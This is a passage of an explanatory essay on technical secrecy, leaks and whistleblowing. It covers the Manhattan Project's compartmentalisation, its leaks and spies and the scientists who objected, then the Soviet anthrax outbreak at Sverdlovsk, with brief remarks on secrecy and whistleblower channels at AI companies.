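# Secrecy, leaks and whistleblowers: from the atomic bomb to AI laboratories

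## What is kept secret, from whom, and how it comes out

Technical secrecy means keeping outsiders ignorant of a programme of research, engineering or surveillance while the work goes on. States have practised it on a large scale since the Second World War, first to hide their work on the atomic bomb and later to hide other weapons and the interception of private communications. Companies practise it to protect their products and sometimes their reputations. More recently, secrecy has also become an issue at frontier AI companies, which train AI models at or near the most capable level of their time.

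Some people inside such programmes have objected to the work, and some have told others what they knew. Employers and governments have called them leakers, whistleblowers or spies, often for much the same act.

### Five things to hide, four audiences

Concealment means keeping outsiders from knowing a programme's existence, purpose, scale, methods or results. A programme can lose one of these secrets and keep the other four. Venona, an American codebreaking effort against Soviet cables, had all five. Its existence was secret, as was its purpose, which was to read encrypted diplomatic traffic, some of which turned out to concern espionage. Its scale was about 3,000 translated messages. Its method exploited a Soviet mistake in making one-time pads, which are sets of pages of random numbers for enciphering messages. The cipher is unbreakable if nobody uses a page twice, but the Soviet manufacturer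 had apparently duplicated some pages. The results were names, including that of Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who passed atomic bomb secrets to Moscow. The National Security Agency's *Venona Story* (2019), an official history, dates the work from February 1943 to October 1980.

An AI company can hide the same five things. A model may exist for months before anyone outside the company hears of it, particularly if the company relies on internal deployment, which means using the model for its own work before or without a public release. Or a model may be well known while the company keeps its training methods, the computing power behind it or its safety test results secret.

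The most important groups to keep secrets from are the public, the legislature, rival states or firms, and the programme's own staff, and managers have different reasons for excluding each. A rival could copy the work or prepare against it. A legislature could cut off funding. *Loose Talk* (Shapin, 2021), a review of Alex Wellerstein's history of American nuclear secrecy, reports that the managers of the atomic bomb project feared losing their funding this way. Staff could reveal what they know, so managers use compartmentalisation, giving each worker only the information the job needs so that few people understand the whole. This reduces the number of informed insiders, the people who know enough to expose what the programme hides, without reducing the workforce.

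Concealment can succeed with one audience and fail completely with another. Elizabeth Bentley, a Soviet courier who went to the American FBI in 1945, told it that the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, had picked up some limited information about the codebreaking during 1944. From 1945 until his arrest in 1950 a KGB agent, Bill Weisband, worked in the Russian section of the codebreakers' headquarters. Kim Philby, a British official spying for Moscow, regularly received summaries of the translations while he was posted to Washington. The American public got its first official release of translations in July 1995, about half a century after the rival had begun to find out. (The knowledge did the Soviets only limited good. As the National Security Agency points out, they could not get the messages back.)

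President Truman may have known less about Venona than Weisband did. Shapin states without qualification that officials kept it from him. *Did Truman Know about Venona?* (CIA Center for the Study of Intelligence, 2000), by the agency's deputy historian, says Truman probably never heard about the messages, but that the evidence is circumstantial. It reports that the FBI sent the White House a "carefully paraphrased" identification of one Soviet source in October 1950, and that nobody has found the document since.

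Pozen's law review article *Deep Secrecy* (2010) offers a scale for comparing cases like this. A secret is shallow if outsiders know, for example, that an agency is withholding photographs but not what they show, and deep if outsiders don't know the photographs exist. The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele drew this distinction for private dealings such as contracts. Pozen applies it to state secrets and treats depth as a continuum that depends on how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they learn it.

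Who knows a secret can matter more than how many people know it. Pozen imagines a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister, known only to intelligence officers and a few White House officials. If a handful of Justice Department lawyers learn of it, the secret becomes much more likely to come out than their number alone would suggest, because their main duty is to enforce the law and they are likely to object. A company that briefs its lawyers or safety researchers on a secret presumably runs a similar risk.

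### Leaks, whistleblowing and espionage

A leak is any unauthorised release of concealed information, deliberate or accidental, whatever the motive. Legal scholars often use the word more narrowly. In *The Leaky Leviathan*, Pozen (2013) found no settled definition and used one in which a government insider passes confidential information to the press, outside any formal process, and expects to stay anonymous. The word "unauthorised" is also hard to apply, because on his account many disclosures in Washington fall somewhere between full authorisation and none.

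Espionage is the passing of secrets to a foreign power. It can leave the public as ignorant as before, as Weisband's spying did.

A whistleblower is an insider who reports what they believe to be wrongdoing or serious danger to someone who could act on it. Researchers often start from the model in *Organizational dissidence* (Near and Miceli, 1985), which draws on theories of motivation and power. The paper defines whistleblowers as current or former members of an organisation who disclose "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control to people or bodies that may be able to act. The practice can be legal, which matters wherever a technology has moved ahead of the law. The whistleblower must lack the authority to stop it. Someone whose job includes reporting misconduct, such as an internal auditor, still counts, but an employee who only suggests improvements does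 not.

These categories overlap. An engineer who takes a safety file to a newspaper has leaked it and may also have blown the whistle. Taking the same file to the company's ombudsman is not a leak, and some scholars would not call it whistleblowing either, because they reserve the word for complaints made outside the organisation. Near and Miceli count both internal and external complaints because, they argue, both challenge the authority of the people in charge.

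Near and Miceli open with an example of an act that could be called either a leak or whistleblowing. A disgruntled employee of a nuclear power company tells the press that top management refuses to correct flaws in the plant. The employer may see this as a leak, motivated by resentment, about technicalities that occur everywhere. The employee sees a safety defect that managers would not fix, and would call going to the press whistleblowing. Neither side is necessarily lying. Near and Miceli observe that what looks illegitimate to one group can look "perfectly correct" to those who run the organisation, because the two apply different rules or because one has information that the other lacks. An inspection could settle how bad the flaws are but not what the employee's motive was, and people judge by motive too. *The Sound of Silence*, from the Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner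 of Canada, calls the line between leaking and whistleblowing "often thin and fuzzy" because observers draw it by the type of wrongdoing and by whether the person seems to have acted for gain or for the benefit of others.

American prosecutors charge leakers largely under the Espionage Act of 1917, even when the recipient was a journalist (American Constitution Society, 2017). Pozen notes that the Act's central provision covers conduct that little resembles classic espionage. It can cover a contractor who gives a classified study to a newspaper, as Daniel Ellsberg did with a history of decision-making in the Vietnam War. Prosecutions for leaks to the media were rare for most of the Act's life. Pozen counted about a dozen in ninety-six years, eight of them under the Obama administration, while an enormous amount of leaking went unpunished.

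### How secrets come out

An exposure route is the way a secret came out. There are six main ones, and a single case may involve several.

- An insider tells someone, whether by leaking to the press, reporting to an authority or defecting to another country.
- An accident gives the secret away. In November 1949 an American senator, arguing on live television for tighter secrecy, blurted out that scientists were working on a weapon "a thousand times" more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb.
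- An outside observer notices something. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Facebook sorted users by "ethnic affinity" and let advertisers exclude some of the groups, an episode that Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes.
- An inspection finds it. The inspector may be an official or, at an AI company, a third-party evaluator: an outside organisation with access to test the company's models or examine its safety practices.
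- A court case forces documents or testimony into the open.
- Someone else makes the same discovery independently. After 1945 academic physicists with no connection to bomb-building drew on the open literature to publish articles with titles such as "How to Make an Atom Bomb".

Courts and inspectors generally need a reason to look, and they have none when a secret is deep, meaning that no outsider suspects it exists. Unredacted's *What Is Deep Secrecy* (2010) notes that it is hard to file a freedom-of-information request for a record that one does not know exists. A lawyer in a discrimination complaint against Facebook had the same difficulty finding plaintiffs. Katyal quotes her as saying, "You don't know, as a Facebook user, what you're not seeing." Insiders, accidents and rediscovery can bring deep secrets out.

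Courts can also end up protecting a secret. Shapin recounts that the American prosecutors who tried Julius and Ethel Rosenberg for atomic espionage could not present the Venona evidence against them without compromising the programme.

A deliberate disclosure usually begins when an employee raises a worry with a manager. Near and Miceli break the process into four decisions. The employee decides whether the activity is wrong, and then whether to report it. The organisation decides whether to stop the activity, and whether to retaliate against the person who reported it. Retaliation is harm done to someone because they reported, such as dismissal, prosecution, harassment or the loss of pay or a security clearance.

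The first round is normally an internal disclosure, to a manager, an ombudsman or a hotline. If nothing happens, the employee may go through the same decisions again and disclose externally, to a regulator, a legislator, an outside expert or a journalist. According to Ethical Systems' *Internal Reporting*, the great majority of employees tell someone inside first, and people go outside after the organisation has punished or discouraged them. Retaliation can itself become a new complaint and start another round.

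Many people never report what they know. The US Merit Systems Protection Board, a federal agency, surveyed 12,000 randomly selected government employees for a 1981 report, and 65 per cent answered. About 80 per cent of respondents put the chance that reporting would do some good among the two most important factors that would motivate them, while about 40 per cent chose protection from retaliation. These are civil servants' own accounts of their motives from more than forty years ago, but they put less emphasis on punishment than public argument about whistleblowers tends to.

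*Call on AI Companies*, an appeal to AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, reports that many of the insiders interviewed did not know, understand or trust their company's internal channels for raising concerns. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using them and thought dismissal less likely. The campaigners chose which remarks to quote, so the quotations don't show how common these views are.

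An insider who goes outside the organization must choose whom to approach and whether to be named. Frances Haugen, who exposed internal research at Facebook, carefully selected one *Wall Street Journal* reporter. An article from the journalists' network GIJN, written after a decade of research on whistleblowing, finds that insiders who succeed often have such allies, who spread the message and offer some protection from reprisals. Others stay anonymous. *Anonymous Sources*, by AIWI, a campaign group for AI whistleblowers, tracked 30 selected anonymous cases between March 2025 and February 2026, 16 of them about AI safety, and gives fear of retaliation as the reason for anonymity.

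### The secrets nobody has found

Researchers can study only the secrets that came out. Because of this selection problem, they cannot calculate a success rate for secrecy directly from the historical record. Suppose organisations have tried to hide N programmes and K of them have become known. The share still secret is 1 − K/N. Historians can estimate K, but nobody knows N. Twenty exposed programmes are consistent with twenty attempts that all failed, or with two hundred attempts of which 90 per cent succeeded.

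The known cases probably also make secrets look shorter-lived than they are, because the sample includes a secret that came out after three years but omits one still intact after sixty. Official declassification helps a little, since it adds programmes that the state chose to reveal, and Shapin points out that secrecy bureaucracies preserve papers that might otherwise have been shredded. But the state chooses what to release, and a private company generally has no comparable archive that it must one day open.

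Hardly any secret is deep if it is described generally enough, which Pozen calls the problem of specification. In 1950, many people would have assumed that the United States tried to read Soviet cables, but very few knew that it was succeeding, or how. Whether Venona "stayed secret" depends on which of those facts one means.

Collections of whistleblower cases also include only those that became known. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines motives and the course of events to help policymakers design a reporting programme for AI. This is a reasonable use of known cases, but they cannot show how many worried employees had the problem fixed on the first day, or gave up and told nobody.

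Because the total number of secrets, N, is unknown, one approach is to estimate how often individuals leak. The leak rate, p, is the probability that one insider who knows a secret exposes it in a given year. Any estimate of p still has to come largely from secrets that were exposed.

### Secrets worth keeping

Some secrecy is legitimate. Trade secrets protect the profits that pay for research, and market economies have long recognised and regulated them. Few people want hydrogen bomb designs published, or laboratory methods for making a dangerous virus spread more easily. Nobody can take such information back once it is out, and a well-meaning leaker may do as much damage as a spy.

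The rules that protect a weapon design can also hide an embarrassment, and an outsider cannot tell which they are doing without seeing the material. Shapin cites the philosopher Sissela Bok, who warned in 1983 that officials appeal to national security to escape scrutiny of neglect, mistakes and abuses. He also reports Wellerstein's view that American nuclear secrecy added little security, because the Soviet Union and China could have developed the science without stealing it, and because uranium and the plants to process it are much harder to move and hide than facts. This argument is strong for nuclear weapons but much weaker where the information is most of the capability, and a biological method or a copy of a trained AI model may be closer to that case.

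Property law often obstructs the disclosure of corporate secrets. Katyal argues that proprietary algorithms are hard to discover and scrutinize, and that American courts too often deny defendants the source code of software that produced the evidence against them. She sees whistleblower protection as one remedy.

Contracts can also restrict what people say. A non-disclosure agreement covers confidential information. A non-disparagement agreement, in which a current or former employee promises not to criticise the company, can silence even someone who would reveal no secret. But according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, some federal agencies have warned that overly broad non-disclosure agreements are unenforceable where they restrict reports of wrongdoing to the government.

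As a compromise, Pozen proposes that states make deep secrets shallower by disclosing that a secret exists while withholding its contents. This could work quite well for a programme's existence, and perhaps its purpose, but less well for its results. A regulator who learns that a company holds unpublished safety tests at least knows what to ask for, but has to read the tests to judge the danger.

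## The Manhattan Project, 1942 to 1945

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs. The US Army took over the American research effort in 1942 and that September put an engineer, General Leslie Groves, in command. Most of the work took place at three sites. Plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs from the common form. Reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, made plutonium, the other bomb material. Los Alamos, a laboratory in the New Mexico mountains under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, designed the weapon.

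The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion. In *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013), the historian Alex Wellerstein points out that this was five times what President Roosevelt had first approved, and that secrecy hid the overrun. He argues that secrecy also hid a change of purpose. The project began as a deterrent against a German bomb, but by 1945 its managers mostly assumed they would use the weapon on Japan.

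### How the Army hid it

Physicists started the secrecy themselves. German chemists discovered fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei, at the end of 1938, and journals printed around a hundred papers on it in 1939. Refugee physicists in the United States asked their colleagues to stop publishing, at first without success. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history, credits a committee set up in April 1940 with getting most American scientists to hold back sensitive papers. Bernstein's *Secrets* recounts that the discoverers of plutonium sent two letters to the *Physical Review*, the leading American physics journal, but the details were not published until after the war.

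The Army then applied compartmentalisation to almost everything. Staff worked in small teams that were not allowed to inspect or discuss each other's work. Engineers divided up the plant blueprints so that no one person saw much of the whole. Suppliers were not allowed to make and assemble an item in the same place, and plant managers split their orders for raw materials among several firms so that none could guess what the materials were for. At Oak Ridge's electromagnetic plant, officials gave the workers a plausible but false account of the process and the product.

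The scientists disliked these limits on sharing information more than anyone. In June 1943, Groves, Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, had to negotiate an agreement that listed what information Chicago and Los Alamos could exchange and named the people who could exchange it. Shapin reports that Oppenheimer persuaded Groves to make an exception inside Los Alamos and let the leaders of the research divisions share their problems at regular colloquia, which helped the work but also increased the number of informed insiders.

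Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist at Chicago, told Congress after the war that without compartmentalisation the United States could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier. Another physicist, Edward Condon, left Los Alamos after a month, largely because of the policy. Groves maintained that compartmentalisation made people more efficient by keeping them to their own jobs. Neither Szilard nor Groves was a neutral judge, and their claims cannot be tested because there was no second project without the policy to compare.

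Names helped a little to keep the project secret. Army engineer districts are named after their region, and this one had its first headquarters in New York. Groves kept the name "Manhattan" for what Wellerstein, in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013), calls its cryptic banality. The code names for Los Alamos, plutonium and Arthur Compton were Site Y, 94 and A. H. Comas.

Isolation worked best at Los Alamos, where the Army ran the town, censored the mail and tried to keep the place out of the newspapers. Oak Ridge and Hanford were too large to hide this way, as the biggest data centres are today. At Hanford the Army had to remove many residents from their land, and some cases went to court. Censorship officials advised that total silence about such events would attract more attention than a few local stories, and Groves agreed to let nearby papers print them. The Army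 instead hid what the sites were for and how they were connected.

### Seven members of Congress

The money was harder to hide, because Congress votes on it. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed wartime research, warned Roosevelt in December 1942 that defending a request before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous" to secrecy. So the project at first spent money that Congress had already appropriated for the Army's engineers.

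By early 1944 the project needed at least $600 million for the coming year, too much to take unnoticed from other parts of the budget. On 18 February Bush, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, met three leaders of the House of Representatives in the Speaker's office. They described the project's history, its cost and the weapon's likely power. In June Stimson and Bush gave four senators the same briefing. All seven legislators promised to get the money approved without a discussion of what it was for.

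They kept the promise. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the *New York Times* reporter Catie Edmondson, describes how $800 million passed Congress under the heading "expediting production". Edmondson read the floor debates in both chambers and found that nobody asked about it. The participants also tried to leave no written record. One senator got his invitation by telephone an hour before the meeting, with instructions not to tell even his staff where he was going.

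Some members of Congress became suspicious anyway. Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican who paid for his own trips to look for waste at military sites, wondered about Oak Ridge because nobody would let him in. In February 1945 he refused to approve the next year's money without more information. Stimson and another congressman talked him out of objecting on the House floor by promising him a visit. In May he and four colleagues spent two days at Oak Ridge and came back ready to support the budget. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating war spending, had also asked questions, but agreed to leave the matter alone when Stimson told him he should. Roosevelt didn't tell Truman about the bomb even after Truman became vice president. Truman got a full account only when Roosevelt died in April 1945.

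### A list of forbidden words

American press censorship during the war was voluntary. The Office of Censorship sent editors and broadcasters lists of subjects to avoid. It could rebuke those who ignored the lists but could not fine them. In June 1943 its director, Byron Price, asked editors and broadcasters not to publish or broadcast anything about atomic energy, atom smashing, cyclotrons, heavy water, uranium or several other elements.

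Groves had resisted this for months. Editors across the country could learn from a list of forbidden subjects which ones mattered, and he feared the list might do more harm than good. He relented when a former newspaper editor in the censorship office insisted there was no other way to keep the story out of the press. Meanwhile, the Army assigned staff to read some 370 newspapers and 70 magazines for anything that had slipped through.

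### What half a million workers knew

Employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, but many more people worked on the bomb at some point because workers kept leaving and being replaced. Construction crews at Hanford turned over at about 20 per cent a month. Wellerstein reads a total of about 610,000 hires off a graph in a once-secret personnel report that runs to the end of 1946. Assuming a steady replacement rate of about 17 per cent a month, he estimates that about 485,000 of them came by August 1945. Both figures may count people twice if they quit and came back. Even so, something like one American in 250 worked on the project during the war.

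Wellerstein guesses, in the book that Shapin reviews, that perhaps 1 per cent of the Manhattan Project's employees knew before Hiroshima that the goal was an atomic weapon. That would be about 1,250 people at the peak, or nearly 5,000 of the roughly half million employed over the whole period. These few thousand matter far more to any estimate of a leak rate than the rest of the workforce. A carpenter who left Hanford in 1943 could have described the fences, the food and the size of the buildings, but could not have told a newspaper what the buildings would produce.

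The project also appealed to workers to keep quiet about what they did know. The Manhattan District History, the project's internal record, says this appeal rested largely on patriotism, loyalty to the men at the front and the advantage of surprise. An employee who broke the secrecy rules usually got a reprimand and a reminder of the Espionage Act.

### Fifteen hundred cases

Information still got out constantly. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (Aftergood, 2014) quotes the project's internal history, which records over 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorised people, about 100 suspected cases of espionage and about 200 of suspected sabotage. Security officers took corrective action over more than 1,200 breaches of the rules for handling classified material. Most of the 1,500 leaks seem to have been careless talk rather than deliberate attempts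 to expose anything.

Some of the counted leaks were not really leaks. In 1943 several Protestant ministers in the South preached sermons that compared the energy in uranium-235, the form used in bombs, with the greater power of God. Investigators traced the idea to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and decided it was harmless. The total therefore depends on how hard the Army looked as well as how much its people talked, and it leaves out any leaks the Army missed.

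Late in 1943 a *Washington Post* columnist reported that a Senate committee was about to investigate a half-billion-dollar War Department project in Washington state. At about the same time, Tennessee papers quoted the head of the state's draft office as saying that the works near Oak Ridge were secretly producing a weapon that might end the war. The Office of Censorship got both stories withdrawn before they spread far. Wellerstein told WQXR, a New York radio station, that a major newspaper broke the atomic censorship rules every couple of weeks. He also said that the president of the University of California, which managed Los Alamos, announced in a speech that the laboratory was working on a death ray. The president did not know what the laboratory was doing.

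A radio broadcast went further and discussed the possibility of an atomic explosion. According to Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source*, the information came from a scientist outside the project who had picked up an inkling of it, probably from project scientists in his city. A friend of his wrote the script. The newsreader had no part in writing it, and because he was travelling, he read it from a small affiliated station where apparently nobody had checked it against the censorship rules.

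The worst slip appeared in the *Cleveland Press* on 13 March 1944. John Raper, a columnist who had been on holiday in New Mexico, described a guarded city called Los Alamos with 5,000 or 6,000 inhabitants. He named Oppenheimer as its director and repeated local reports of huge explosions and of mechanics who never finished the article they were making. Wellerstein, who reprints the piece in *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (2013), thinks an attentive spy would have learned from it where to look. Groves had Raper investigated and considered having him drafted and sent to the Pacific, but dropped the idea when he learned that Raper was in his sixties.

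### Why the leaks did not add up

Raper's article shows one reason. Alongside accurate details, he printed guesses about poison gas and a beam that could stop aircraft engines in flight. Wartime newspapers were full of stories about fantastic weapons, and his readers could not tell the true rumour from the false ones. Because of compartmentalisation, most of the people who talked could not have known which was true either.

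The censors also kept publications from building on each other's stories. *Time* magazine wanted to follow the Cleveland article with one on atom-smashing research, but the Office of Censorship prevented it. Exposing a secret usually takes a second reporter to confirm what the first has found and a third to ask an official about it, but under censorship each leak tended to end with the paper that had printed it.

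Occasionally someone who knew the real secret talked, and a senior figure used his personal authority to keep it from spreading. Sam Rayburn, the Speaker of the House, later told a historian that he had seen one of the seven briefed members talking to a journalist and had guessed the subject from the man's guilty face. Rayburn took the journalist aside and told him that a good American would not write about it, and no story appeared. Edmondson points out that the journalist's editors might have refused the story anyway, since he would have had only one source, in wartime, for a claim about a secret super-weapon.

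Time helped as well. The Army had to keep the secret for about three years, during a war that most of the workers supported.

### What Moscow learned

The Soviet Union found out early, and one clue came from the physicists' own efforts to keep their work secret. Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, had helped discover in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck by anything, and he expected Western colleagues to respond to the result. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force, he looked through the foreign journals in a university library at Voronezh. He found no response and hardly anything on fission, although the subject had recently filled the journals. The well-known American and British physicists were no longer publishing on it. Flerov concluded that they were working on a bomb in secret, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging that the Soviet Union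 build one too.

Flerov could draw this inference because he knew which papers to expect. A reader new to physics would have noticed only that few papers on uranium appeared that year. Flerov could tell from the missing papers that a programme existed and roughly what it was for, but not how large it was or how it worked. It is less certain how much his letter mattered, because Soviet agents in London had obtained British reports on the feasibility of a uranium bomb in 1941, before he worked out that a programme existed.

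The spies reached the American project soon afterwards, and project security officers and the FBI caught some of them. By February 1943 investigators knew that Communist sympathisers at the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley, California, were passing information to the Soviet consulate in San Francisco. The laboratory dismissed the suspects, and the Army conscripted those it could and gave them harmless postings where it could watch them. In early 1944 a Soviet agent trained as an engineer made contacts at the Chicago laboratory and sent technical information to the Soviet consulate in New York before the FBI discovered him. One of his suspected contacts, an army reserve officer, had already left for a posting in northern Canada with highly classified papers in his luggage.

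These successes misled the people who achieved them. *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) quotes the internal history's claim that prompt action in each case had kept any substantial amount of information from getting out. Nobody in American security suspected the spies at Los Alamos until after the war.

Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who came with the British team, knew more than the others. He worked on implosion, the method of squeezing plutonium with explosives until it detonates, and gave the Soviets a detailed description of the bomb. He confessed in 1950 that he had begun spying in Britain, soon after he joined the bomb work there in 1941, so the National Counterintelligence Center's date of June 1945 for his first handover is too late. Theodore Hall, a Harvard physicist, was 19 when he approached Soviet intelligence in New York in the autumn of 1944.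 He also described implosion, and later said he had feared what an American monopoly of the bomb might lead to.

David Greenglass, an Army machinist at Los Alamos, passed on rough sketches of parts he had helped to make. Compartmentalisation limited what he could give away, as intended, but it did much less to limit physicists who needed to understand the whole weapon to do their jobs. Fuchs and Hall did not know about each other, so Moscow could compare their accounts to check that neither was feeding it false information.

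The three men's fates had little to do with how much they had revealed. A British court sentenced Fuchs to fourteen years in prison. Greenglass got fifteen after testifying against his sister Ethel Rosenberg and her husband Julius, whom the United States executed in 1953. The FBI questioned Hall in 1951, but the main evidence against him came from the Venona decryptions, and prosecutors never charged him. The public learned his name when the government released the translations in the 1990s.

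### The scientists who objected

All three spies gave the secret to a foreign government, while the best-known objectors inside the project kept it and either objected through internal channels or left.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team, had joined because he feared a German bomb. In March 1944 he was living at Los Alamos with James Chadwick, the team's leader, when Groves came to dinner and remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat describes his shock in his 1985 article, *Leaving the Bomb Project*. By the end of the year it was clear that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, and he asked to go home but did not try to change the policy.

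Security officers responded by showing Chadwick a thick file that portrayed Rotblat as a spy who planned to carry the secrets to the Soviets. According to Rotblat, he had broken a rule by meeting an acquaintance in Santa Fe, but most of the file was invented and easy to disprove because the agents had put dates on conversations that never took place. The head of security conceded that the file was worthless but forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. Colleagues heard that he was leaving because he was worried about his wife in Poland. *Rotblat* (2009), from a blog on the history of Pugwash, the scientists' disarmament movement he later helped to found, adds that his belongings disappeared on the train journey home.

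The Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project for moral reasons. Wellerstein, in *The "Doubts" of General Groves* (2012), cautions that the story is more complicated than it is usually told, and that it apparently did not become public until Rotblat's own article some forty years later. Much of the detail therefore rests on Rotblat's memory. He was ordered to keep his reasons to himself, which explains why his departure influenced nobody at the time.

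The Chicago scientists tried to influence the decision on whether and how to use the bomb. They had finished their main work by the spring of 1945 and had time to think about what would follow. James Franck, a German-born Nobel laureate, had joined the laboratory on the understanding that he could put his views on the bomb's use to top officials. He chaired a committee of seven that included Szilard and the chemist Glenn Seaborg. The Franck Report, dated 11 June 1945, argued that America could not keep its monopoly for more than a few years, and that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for international control. It asked the government to demonstrate the bomb first, in a desert or on a barren island, in front of observers from many countries.

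Franck took the report to Washington to give to Stimson but did not get to see him. Compton left it with Stimson's office, along with a covering note in which he objected that the committee had not considered the lives that using the bomb might save. A few days later a panel of four senior physicists, including Compton and Oppenheimer, advised that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. Historians doubt that Stimson ever read the report. Franck suffered no obvious penalty. That September he told a conference in Chicago that the Army had been right to be unrelenting about secrecy, although it had come at a "stiff price" in wasted talent and time.

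Szilard, who had helped to start the effort in 1939 by drafting the letter in which Albert Einstein warned Roosevelt about uranium, tried to reach Truman in May 1945. The White House sent him to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who was unmoved. In July he petitioned the president not to use atomic bombs unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender, and even then to weigh the moral responsibility involved. The final version of the petition, dated 17 July, the day after the first test, carried 70 signatures from the Chicago laboratory. Oppenheimer discouraged its circulation at Los Alamos.

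The petition went through official channels, which took up most of the time left before the bomb was used. Szilard gave it to Compton, who sent it to Groves's deputy, who sent it to Groves. It reached Stimson's office on 1 August, while Truman was still at the Potsdam conference in Germany, and there is no sign that Truman saw it before the attack on Hiroshima five days later. When Szilard asked later that month to publish it, the Army told him it was secret.

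Groves had wanted to be rid of Szilard long before the petition. In October 1942, nearly three years earlier, he drafted a letter asking the attorney general to intern Szilard as an enemy alien for the rest of the war. Stimson refused to sign it, and Groves had Szilard followed instead. The petition can't have caused that treatment, though it didn't improve Groves's opinion of him.

It is hard to say how many scientists agreed with the petition. In July the Chicago laboratory polled 150 of its scientists, and only 15 per cent wanted the military to use the bomb in whatever way was most effective. The largest group, 46 per cent, chose a "military demonstration in Japan" followed by a chance to surrender, but the phrase was vague and some of them may have meant an attack on a city. Wellerstein judges that nobody in power took the Chicago proposals seriously. Fewer than a dozen people were deciding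 wartime policy on the bomb, and the scientists could not appeal to anyone else without breaking the law.

Eugene Rabinowitch, who wrote much of the Franck Report, lay awake before Hiroshima wondering whether to tell the American people, through the press, about the plan to use the atomic bomb, he said in a 1971 letter to the *New York Times*. He did not tell them, but by 1971 he thought that he would have been right to.

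### Kept from whom?

Most Americans learned of the project on 6 August 1945, when Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima. Six days later the government released the Smyth Report, a general technical history. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, people were astounded that the government had secretly built an enterprise with factories and a workforce comparable to those of the American car industry. Byron Price of the Office of Censorship called it the "best-kept single secret of the war". History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project* traces the phrase to a *New York Times* report of 9 August.

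Price was thinking of the American public and the wartime enemy, and his claim holds up fairly well for the public. Politicians and journalists in Washington are a partial exception. Wellerstein says the Army's work on an atomic super-weapon was something of an open secret among them before Hiroshima. But nobody published a confirmed account, and most of the people who paid for the bomb did not know it.

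Germany and Japan seem to have learned almost nothing about the project, but it is harder to judge how much of this was due to secrecy. When British officers secretly recorded captured German physicists hearing the news of Hiroshima, the physicists' first reaction was disbelief. Wellerstein attributes the Axis powers' ignorance largely to their weak intelligence inside the United States, which missed clues as plain as the *Cleveland Press* article. The same precautions might have looked careless against a better-informed enemy. The project leaders found no evidence of German espionage against them, so their defences never faced a serious test from Germany.

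Wellerstein's case that the secret was poorly kept rests mainly on the Soviet Union. Groves said that the aim was to keep as much knowledge as possible from all other nations, not just Germany and Japan, and by that standard the project failed, even though the Soviets were allies at the time. At Potsdam, two weeks before Hiroshima, Truman told Stalin that the United States had a terrible new weapon, and Stalin seemed oddly unimpressed. Truman had known about the bomb for three months, while Soviet intelligence had been collecting reports on the work since 1941.

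## Hidden weapons programmes from the Cold War to 2002

The Manhattan Project had to stay secret for about three years, during a war and with help from press censors. Later weapons programmes had to be hidden for much longer in peacetime, often from foreign governments that were looking for them. Guards and silence were not enough, because the people who ran these programmes might have to explain a large new building in the desert to a visiting diplomat. They needed cover stories about what a site was for, and the most successful ones were mostly true.

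### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans germ weapons, and then built the largest known programme to make them. An agency called Biopreparat did much of the work. The government set it up in April 1974 as an apparently civilian producer of vaccines and medicines. It employed 30,000 to 40,000 people, and some of its plants could make either drugs or weapons. The armed forces also had their own laboratories, including Compound 19 in the south of Sverdlovsk, an industrial city of 1.2 million people about 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow.

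In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Anthrax mainly affects grazing animals, but people can catch it by handling an infected animal, eating its meat or breathing in spores. Soviet officials said that the dead had eaten contaminated meat. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes how thoroughly the city acted on this explanation. Posters warned people against uninspected meat, and officials stopped vehicles coming from the south and burned any meat they found. Fire brigades also washed down trees and the outsides of buildings, which contaminated meat would not normally require. The KGB confiscated the hospital records.

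Western newspapers reported the outbreak early in 1980, and American officials blamed an accident at a military plant. But Soviet and then Russian officials hid the cause. According to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*, they blamed diseased meat or natural causes for ten years.

In 1988 two Soviet doctors who had dealt with the outbreak came to the United States to present their account. They described 96 patients and said that 79 had the intestinal form of the disease, 17 had the skin form and none had the inhaled form. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had repeatedly asked Moscow to let independent scientists investigate, attended with three of his later co-authors. The four thought the doctors' account was plausible but needed more evidence.

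The case was plausible because much of it was true. Anthrax had been present among animals in the region since before 1917, and sheep and cattle south of the city had died of it that April. The doctors' American audience could not have known that the animals had breathed in the same cloud as the people.

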